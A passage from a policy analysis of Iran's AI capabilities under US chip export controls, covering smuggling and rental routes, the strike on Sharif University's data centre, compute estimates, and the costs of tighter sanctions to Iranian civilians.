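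The evidence is much better for uses that need few or no chips inside Iran. Iranian hackers have used Google's Gemini to write malicious software and to invent people their targets might trust. In one case, the security company Group-IB found emojis in the debugging text of a malicious program, a sign that an AI model had written part of the code. Recorded Future sees the clearest benefit in propaganda. One group, whose customers include the Iranian government, uses AI to make two-minute videos with Lego-style characters in about a day. Gemini runs in Google's data centres, so denying Iran chips does not stop these hackers, though Google can close their accounts. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* reports that Iran and its proxies also use models with published weights, which nobody can withdraw.

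In Iran, companies linked to the IRGC and the intelligence ministry have used FindFace, a Russian face-recognition system, since August 2019, according to company records leaked to the journalism group Forbidden Stories. Recorded Future thinks the authorities very likely used FindFace against protesters in January 2026, although an internet shutdown makes this hard to verify. A shortage of advanced chips would barely limit FindFace's use.

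### The strike on Sharif University

On 5 April 2026, a US-Israeli strike hit a data centre at Sharif University. The Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Strikes*, citing the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports that the data centre supported Iran's AI platform and thousands of other digital services. No casualties were reported.

The European Union, Britain and Japan had already sanctioned Sharif for its part in military and missile projects. The number of chips in the building and the number that survived are not public. If the building held most of the GPUs that Afshin's office had bought, the strike may have done more damage to the state programme in one evening than years of export controls. If the GPU farm was somewhere else, the loss could be modest. The report suggests that the platform was in use by April, though it does not show that the final version promised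 for March had been released.

### How much of Iran's lag comes from chip denial

Iran was behind in AI well before the war, as Asadi acknowledged a year earlier, so bombing cannot explain the original lag. The possible causes are the chip embargo, a small budget, unreliable electricity and emigration.

The lag formula from the comparison of China and the United States gives a rough idea of how much chip prices and money matter. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the computing power of nearly 1.2 million H100s. The table assumes that Iran spends its whole budget on H100s and that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

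| Iran's budget | Price per H100 | H100s | Colossus 2's advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $115 million | $90,000 | 1,300 | 900 times | 35 months |
| $115 million | $30,000 | 3,800 | 300 times | 30 months |
| $8 billion | $90,000 | 89,000 | 13 times | 13 months |
| $8 billion | $30,000 | 267,000 | 4 times | 8 months |

Paying triple adds about six months to the lag. Having $115 million instead of the proposed $8 billion adds almost two years. The formula is too simple for the exact figures to mean much, especially for a country so far behind, but the difference between the two effects is large. At its present budget, Iran seems to lack money more than chips.

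If Iran had a budget in the billions, chip supply would become the main limit. Smugglers took two years to bring an estimated 466,000 chips into China, which has far more dealers and buyers than Iran. They probably couldn't get 89,000 into Iran without driving up the price or attracting investigators' attention.

A comparison based on purchases also leaves out renting, which is easier. Iranians cannot use Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. If they could rent H100s at $2.50 an hour, $115 million would pay for 46 million chip-hours, and training Llama 3.1 took roughly 26 million. Iran could then train a model of that size within months without building a data centre. The ban on services therefore does more harm than the price of smuggled hardware, at least to a developer who wants to train one large model.

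The embargo also makes some of the other problems worse. It keeps out foreign investors and reduces the government's income, which leaves less money for AI. These effects come from sanctions as a whole, so they would continue if Washington lifted only the chip restrictions.

Electricity limits a large programme more than a small one. About 1,300 H100s, with their servers and cooling, need roughly 2 megawatts, which a few diesel generators can supply during a power cut. A cluster of 267,000 would need about 400 megawatts around the clock. Soliman argues that Iran has plenty of oil and gas but lacks the stable power supply, modern grid and cooling systems that large data centres need. The war has made this worse. Iran International reports that the country is heading into winter with a third of its gas capacity lost.

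Emigration is harder to measure. The Hoover Institution's *Iran's S&T Ecosystem* (2025) puts the employment rate among Iranian graduates at 50 percent and says poor prospects lead many students to consider leaving. The National reports that AI graduates are leaving because demand for their skills is low. More chips would create some jobs for these graduates but would not make Iranian companies richer or Tehran safer.

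Iranian researchers still work with American colleagues despite the hardware embargo. Their joint papers rose from 2,051 in 2015 to 5,153 in 2024, according to the Hoover Institution, so a lack of knowledge is probably not the main reason Iran lags in AI. Karami says too little research gets from the laboratory to the market, which would hold back Iranian AI even if Iran could buy chips legally.

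Other countries give a rough idea of how Iran would do without the embargo. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are well ahead of Iran, but they have money and reliable power as well as American chips, so it is unclear how much of their lead is due to the chips. Countries with incomes closer to Iran's are a better comparison. Most could buy AI chips freely for years, yet hardly any has trained a model near the frontier. Without the embargo, Iran would probably have better civilian AI services and perhaps one or two large models of its own, but it would still be a long way from the top ten countries in AI.

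## Ways to tighten the controls on Iran

The US embargo already forbids almost every sale that a new chip rule for Iran could cover. Washington can therefore tighten the controls only by making its bans harder to evade, or by getting other governments and companies to adopt them. Iran can still buy chips through neighbouring countries, rent them abroad or buy Chinese ones. It can also pay foreign companies for AI services or download openly available models. How well measures against these options would work depends heavily on how much computing power Iran wants.

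### How many chips a modest project needs

Suppose an Iranian laboratory wants to train a Persian language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes:

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations

If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, 27 H100s would finish the smaller project in 90 days, and four ordinary servers hold 32 H100s. Training a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, on 6 trillion tokens would take about 260 H100s four months. Chang Guang's satellite-image models needed less than a third as much computation as the smaller project.

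The table compares these projects with a cluster of 10,000 chips. It assumes that an eight-chip server weighs 130 kilograms, that each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, and that Iranian buyers pay $90,000 per chip. The last row also assumes that customs officers open 2 percent of packages at random and that each package holds one server, so the chance that they find at least one of n servers is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

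| | 32 H100s | 264 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 4 | 33 | 1,250 |
| Weight | 0.5 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 160 tonnes |
| Power | 50 kilowatts | 400 kilowatts | 15 megawatts |
| Cost in Iran | $3 million | $24 million | $900 million |
| Compared with the remote-access threshold | 4 percent | 35 percent | 13 times |
| Chance that officers find at least one server | 8 percent | 49 percent | Almost 100 percent |

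In all three cases the buyer loses only 2 percent of the servers on average. Random checks would almost certainly reveal the large programme, but they would barely slow the small ones. The large cluster would also need a substantial power supply and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and it would cost nearly eight times the state's AI budget. Four servers could run in a university basement, and investigators would probably need an informer or a careless dealer to find them.

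Iranian dealers have allegedly moved far more equipment than this. Iran Herald's *Tech CEO held in US for supplying restricted equipment* reports the charges against Jamshid Ghomi, who ran a Tehran technology company and lived in California. Prosecutors say he bought controlled equipment more than 400 times through eBay and PayPal between 2011 and 2015. From 2014 to 2018 he allegedly sent more than 250 tonnes of hardware to Iran through Dubai, about 60 times the weight of the 33 servers. No court has yet tested the charges, but if they are true, he was arrested at least five years after the last of those shipments.

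### What the controls on Russia achieved

Russia is the best available test of a broad chip embargo on a country that can buy from China instead. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others restricted exports of chips, other electronics and machine tools. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a Kyiv School of Economics study, tracked imports of 50 types of goods that matter most to Russian weapons. It used records from Russia's trading partners because Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures.

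The value of these imports fell by more than half and stayed low for a long time, although Russia's arms factories needed more of them than before. China's share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to at least 75 percent. By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid, but across all its suppliers Russia paid less than 50 percent above the world price for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such price estimates depend heavily on the method, and they do not claim that the controls caused the changes.

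Bank of Finland economists Korhonen and Simola (2025) are more confident. In *From sanctions to price surges*, they found that Russia paid more for sanctioned goods even when they came from countries that had not imposed sanctions, and took this as strong evidence that the sanctions limit supply. Turkish sellers, for example, raised prices by 25 to 55 percent compared with their other exports, according to Fortune (2025). Trade values alone can hide this effect. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but got 13 percent fewer, so the price per bearing roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02).

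Ukrainian authorities regularly find Western chips in Russian weapons despite the controls. Hong Kong replaced the Western suppliers of processors and controllers, but Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of the chips from Hong Kong are still Western products sent by a longer route.

Further tightening would probably affect Iran less than the 2022 controls affected Russia. Russia lost a large legal trade that year, whereas Iran lost its own long ago and already pays triple for AI chips. The demand is also different. A factory that builds missiles or drones needs new parts every month, so halving the supply cuts its output, but a laboratory needs to buy its 32 chips only once and can use them for years.

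North Korea shows how much a state can do under an even wider ban. In 2017 the UN Security Council barred all member states from selling it machinery or electronics. North Korea has since tested missiles that could reach the United States, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. A poor country can evidently complete the few projects its rulers care about most, especially if a powerful neighbour stops enforcing the ban.

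### Resale through neighbouring countries

The United Arab Emirates has been Iran's main supplier. CSIS's *Preventing Iran’s Military Reconstitution* reports that 95 percent of the UAE's direct non-oil exports to Iran in 2024 were re-exports of other countries' goods. Emirati authorities respect UN sanctions but usually decline to enforce American or European ones. The UN sanctions that returned in September 2025 cover nuclear, missile and arms-related goods. Adding AI chips by name would take a Security Council resolution, which China or Russia could veto.

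The war may do more than any rule to close this route through the Emirates. Iran fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the Emirates between February and May 2026. The Emirates closed its embassy in Tehran but has not announced a change in trade policy. Washington also has leverage, because the Emirates wants Nvidia's best chips and BIS can attach conditions to the licences.

Trade has already begun to move to other routes. On 25 April Pakistan allowed goods from third countries to cross its territory to Iran by road, which also helped clear 3,000 containers stuck at Karachi, according to The Soufan Center (2026). American officials did not react publicly. Hatem (2026) counts six such routes in *Pakistan opens overland trade routes to Iran amid US naval blockade*. Alhurra's *Iran Dodges Hormuz Blockade Through Iraq* describes militias smuggling missile and drone parts across the Iraqi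 border. Goods can also cross the Caspian Sea from Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan or Turkmenistan, whose officials have few resources to check buyers.

The US naval blockade of Iranian ports, which began on 13 April, has raised transport costs, but not enough to matter for chips. Bloomberg's *Iran Turns to China Rail Link to Try to Bypass US Blockade* (2026) reports that freight trains from Xi'an, China, to Tehran now run every three or four days instead of once a week, and that shipping a 40-foot container costs up to $7,000. One container could carry all 33 servers in the larger project, so freight would add about 0.03 percent to their price.

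CSIS recommends copying two measures the EU uses against Russia. Since December 2023, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to put a "no re-export to Russia" clause in their contracts. The EU can also ban sales of particular goods to a third country that passes them on to Russia. It first did so in April 2026, for some machine tools and telecommunications equipment sold to Kyrgyzstan. Neither measure covers Iran yet. The published trade figures do not separate the clause's effect from that of the other controls.

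Both measures would fill a gap, because European and Japanese controls generally stop applying after the first export. They would help less with AI chips than with machine tools, since American re-export rules still apply to an Nvidia chip after it is resold. For chips, BIS could instead use the November rule to add countries to the five for which exporters need a licence because of diversion risk. Turkey is the obvious candidate, as exporters can send AI chips there without a licence unless one of the other tests applies. Requiring a licence would burden honest Turkish buyers and annoy a NATO ally.

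Trade records can show whether goods are getting through. Iran reports buying far more machine tools and controllers from Turkey than Turkey reports selling to it, and CSIS thinks Turkish middlemen may explain the difference. Officials can also look for countries that suddenly import servers without building data centres. These methods have limits even for much larger flows. *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023) found sharp growth in some exports to Russia from Central Asia and the Caucasus, but three years later Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union with its neighbours. Servers worth $8 million at world prices would be too small to show up in such figures.

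Checking each chip's location by its response time would work as well for one server as for a thousand. But Dubai is only about 150 kilometres from the Iranian coast, so the reply would have to arrive within a millisecond to show that the chip was not in Iran.

### Renting computing power

Renting is the cheapest way for Iran to get a small amount of computing power. At $2.50 an hour per H100, the larger project would cost about $1.9 million to rent, compared with $24 million to buy. The smaller one would cost about $170,000 to rent.

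The November 2026 rule covers companies with headquarters in Iran, because Iran is in Country Group D:5. But its threshold equals about 760 H100s, and both projects are far below that. BIS chose that level to stop companies from training and running advanced models, so the rule is working as intended when it doesn't cover a customer with 264 chips. It would matter if Iran tried to rent a large cluster in one place. The rule also refers to companies, so it may not apply to an Iranian who rents chips as an individual.

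BIS could set a much lower threshold for Iran, or none. Operators in places like Frankfurt or Kuala Lumpur would then have to check every customer's identity to make sure none was Iranian, including thousands of students and small companies that rent eight chips at a time. A front company in Istanbul with a local director would probably pass these checks. To reduce the burden, BIS could require checks only for rentals that last for weeks, because training a model takes much longer than most small jobs.

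Operators are better placed than customs officers to notice when this fails. They can see logins from Iranian networks, payments from unrelated third parties, and a new customer with no obvious business that keeps 264 chips busy for four months. But they have little reason to look without a rule or the threat of a penalty. Rented access is easier to stop than smuggling, because an operator can cut off a renter at once and nobody can recall a smuggled server.

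### Chinese chips and secondary sanctions

Huawei's chip shortage would not prevent small sales to Iran. The larger project would need about 330 to 440 Ascend 910Cs, depending on how well they perform, which is at most 0.03 percent of the 1.5 million Ascends that Huawei may make in 2026. Chinese chips can also be subject to the foreign direct product rule because their makers use American tools, so Huawei might already need a licence for such a sale, but BIS has little left to threaten it with.

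The case of the chipmaker SMIC raises the same problem. *China’s top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military* (Holland and Alper, 2026) quotes two unnamed American officials who said in March that SMIC had been sending chipmaking tools to Iran's military for about a year, almost certainly with training. SMIC did not respond to the report, and has denied ties to China's military industry. If the officials are right, more than five years on a US blacklist did not deter the company. The tools would be useful for simpler electronics but are very unlikely to let Iran make AI chips, which SMIC itself struggles to produce.

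The US government's stronger threat is a secondary sanction, which punishes foreigners for dealing with Iran even when no American is involved. It usually cuts them off from American banks and so from most dollar payments. On 29 September 2026 the US government sanctioned 13 people and organisations, some of them in Russia, China, Hong Kong and Pakistan, over Iranian weapons purchases. They included the Beijing representative of Iran's defence ministry (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement*).

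Secondary sanctions work best on companies with a lot to lose, such as a large Chinese bank with branches in New York, and much less well on a small Hong Kong trader that can close and reopen under another name. The evidence from Russia is discouraging. In December 2023 President Biden threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the prices China charged Russia, though some banks may have refused payments without affecting prices. Trade between China and Russia fell in 2025, but BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that it grew by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2026, though most of that trade is in ordinary goods.

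Iran has also made its payments harder to trace. Reuters identified more than 5,000 agencies that share the Tehran address of Iran's defence ministry, according to Stephen N R's summary of its investigation, *Inside Iran's $2.3b secret military supply network*. One of them imported $2.3 billion of military-related goods between January 2025 and June 2026. The records for 97 percent of the shipments Reuters reviewed showed no currency transfer, which let Iran pay with money it already held abroad. Reuters found no evidence that Western governments had sanctioned the numbered agencies individually. The larger AI project would cost about 1 percent of the value of that one agency's imports.

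American courts can punish only the people they can reach. In July 2026, a court in Boston convicted an Iranian-born engineer of conspiring to export technology that could be used in drones, according to Raymond's *Iranian-born engineer convicted in US of exporting technology to Iran* (2026). In an older case, defendants allegedly told a manufacturer that servers for an Iranian bank were going to Slovenia. Two of them are probably in Iran, according to Iran Watch's *Two Iranian Men Charged by Federal Grand Jury*. Chinese middlemen are also mostly out of reach. The US Justice Department accuses an employee of a Chinese company of helping the IRGC buy American parts for attack drones, in *Iranian National Charged with Unlawfully Procuring Microelectronics Used in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*.

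A large Chinese company or bank would be a more effective target, but Beijing can retaliate. Its restrictions on rare earths led Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule in 2025, and a few hundred Ascend chips would hardly be worth another dispute like that. CSIS says that controls on foreigners also strain alliances and encourage companies to redesign their products without American parts. Washington could save the threat against large Chinese companies and banks for a sale large enough to matter, and in the meantime watch Iranian research papers and job advertisements for mentions of Huawei's AI software.

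### Satellite images and other finished services

A foreign company can do the AI work itself and sell Iran the result. According to InternetUA's *ЗМІ пов’язали чипи NVIDIA з атаками Ірану на військові бази США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a CNBC report, the IRGC bought one of Chang Guang's satellites in September 2024. The Financial Times later reported that Iran's forces had used it during the war, but China's foreign ministry denied this. Recorded Future cites an Australian report that the IRGC may also have used images from MizarVision, a Chinese company whose AI labels military sites.

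According to the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, Chang Guang kept helping the Houthis despite US sanctions on the company, even after Washington raised the matter with Beijing. The US could also sanction the company's foreign customers and the firms that sell its pictures. This would cost Chang Guang money, but only Beijing could stop the sales.

Washington has more influence over American companies. In April 2026 it asked them to withhold pictures of the Middle East, and Planet Labs restricted access to images taken since 9 March, according to International Business Times UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. Such restrictions also affect journalists and aid workers, who use the same pictures, and researchers such as CSIS, which relied on commercial satellite images to assess the war damage in Iran. Iran can also still get Chinese images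 and information from people on the ground. The US Treasury says that Dadenegar, an IRGC front company, used a website to ask for the locations of American and Israeli equipment.

American chatbots are another finished service. Recorded Future reports that a hacking group probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry used ChatGPT to improve a script for an attack on an American vehicle-tracking company in April 2026. The embargo bars OpenAI from serving such a customer, but OpenAI first has to recognise the customer. AI companies publish reports on the misuse they find, so outsiders can see some of the failures.

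Russia is the hardest supplier to influence. The Economist, as cited by Recorded Future, described a Russian proposal to give Iran training and drones that resist jamming. The United States has few economic penalties left to impose on Russia, so the practical options are to intercept deliveries or defend against the drones.

### Models that anyone can download

Export controls are least effective against models with published weights. Even a model with 70 billion parameters fits on a memory card. If download sites blocked Iranian IP addresses, a user could connect through another country or ask a friend to copy the file.

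The control on model weights that BIS removed in November had never applied to published weights. A government that wanted to keep openly published models from Iran would have to stop developers from publishing them. Many of the best come from Chinese companies, so Beijing would have to agree, and researchers and businesses everywhere would lose access too. It would also be hard to tell if the ban had failed, because a private copy leaves few traces.

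A shortage of chips still limits how much Iran can do with a published model, but it does little to constrain small groups. By the earlier per-chip estimate, 32 H100s could in theory serve almost 10,000 people at once, many more than a hacking team or a propaganda office needs.

### Costs to Iranian civilians and researchers

Higher prices hurt Iranian companies and universities before they hurt the armed forces. A defence ministry that imports billions of dollars of goods can pay triple for 32 chips, but a start-up that wants to build a Persian tutoring program or a hospital that wants software to read X-rays often can't. BIS can license sales for humanitarian purposes, but a seller may decide that one small order is not worth the legal risk.

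Companies also tend to go further than sanctions require. In 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of some people living outside Iran because they had links to the country, and later apologised. GitHub, an American code-sharing site, restricted Iranian users in 2019 and did not get a US licence to restore full service until 2021. If data centres had to check every small customer for links to Iran, some would probably turn away Iranian students in Toronto or Berlin.

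In August 2026, the suspension of a licence for conferences made academic contact harder too. Less contact may slow military research a little, but it also cuts off scientists who publish openly, whose papers are one of the few ways outsiders can see what Iranian laboratories can do.

BIS and OFAC could reduce these harms without weakening the controls much. They could base checks on where a customer works and who controls it, rather than on nationality, and keep the exemption for online communication. They could also license supervised access to a few rented chips for medical or university research, with the operator keeping a record of the work. A dishonest user could still misuse such access, but an American operator could see the misuse and cut off the access. The current presumption of denial makes such licenses unlikely in the near future.

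### Whether other measures matter more

CSIS lists four kinds of goods that Iran most urgently needs to rebuild its forces: equipment to clear sunken ships from its ports, machine tools, drone components and marine engines. AI chips are not on the list, which CSIS says is incomplete. Recorded Future concludes that AI sped up what Iran was already doing in 2026, but that Iran's strength came from cheap drones, massed missiles and its position beside the Strait of Hormuz.

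Machine tools offer a better point of control than small numbers of chips. A computer-controlled machine tool needs a controller to turn instructions into precise movements. Japan's Fanuc makes the controllers for an estimated 50 to 60 percent of these machines worldwide, and Germany's Siemens for another 20 to 25 percent. Even Chinese manufacturers use them, including one that says it supplies Iran. If Japan and Germany extended their controls to resale, the rules could affect Chinese machines as well. Iran's factories would also keep needing spare parts, the kind of steady demand that the controls on Russia reduced. But China could develop its own controllers, much as it is trying to replace ASML's machines.

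Better defences can help regardless of the attacker's hardware. Recorded Future cites a finding that an attacker using AI could, in under five minutes, list American industrial devices that still use known default passwords. Changing those passwords would protect the devices from an Iranian hacker, whichever AI model the hacker used. Simola (2026) similarly argues in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* that sanctions alone will not stop Russia, so Ukraine still needs money and weapons.

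These measures compete with chip controls for officials' time more than for money. An export officer in Dubai who spends hours looking for four servers has less time for engines or machine tools. The table gives a rough judgement of what each option would achieve against a small project and a large cluster.

| Measure | Project of 32 to 264 chips | Cluster of 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter checks in transit countries | Small effect | Large effect |
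| A lower rental threshold for Iran | Moderate effect if operators check customers | Little change, since the current threshold applies at a single site |
| Secondary sanctions on Chinese sellers | Small effect | Moderate to large effect |
| Limits on American satellite images | Almost none | Almost none |
| Limits on published models | Almost none without Beijing | Almost none without Beijing |

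A chip embargo would become more important if Iran's income recovered or if AI agents made large amounts of computing power more useful in war. Iran would then want a cluster of thousands of chips, which the United States would have a good chance of finding. Investigators could look for bulk orders and new power connections while Iran was still building the cluster.
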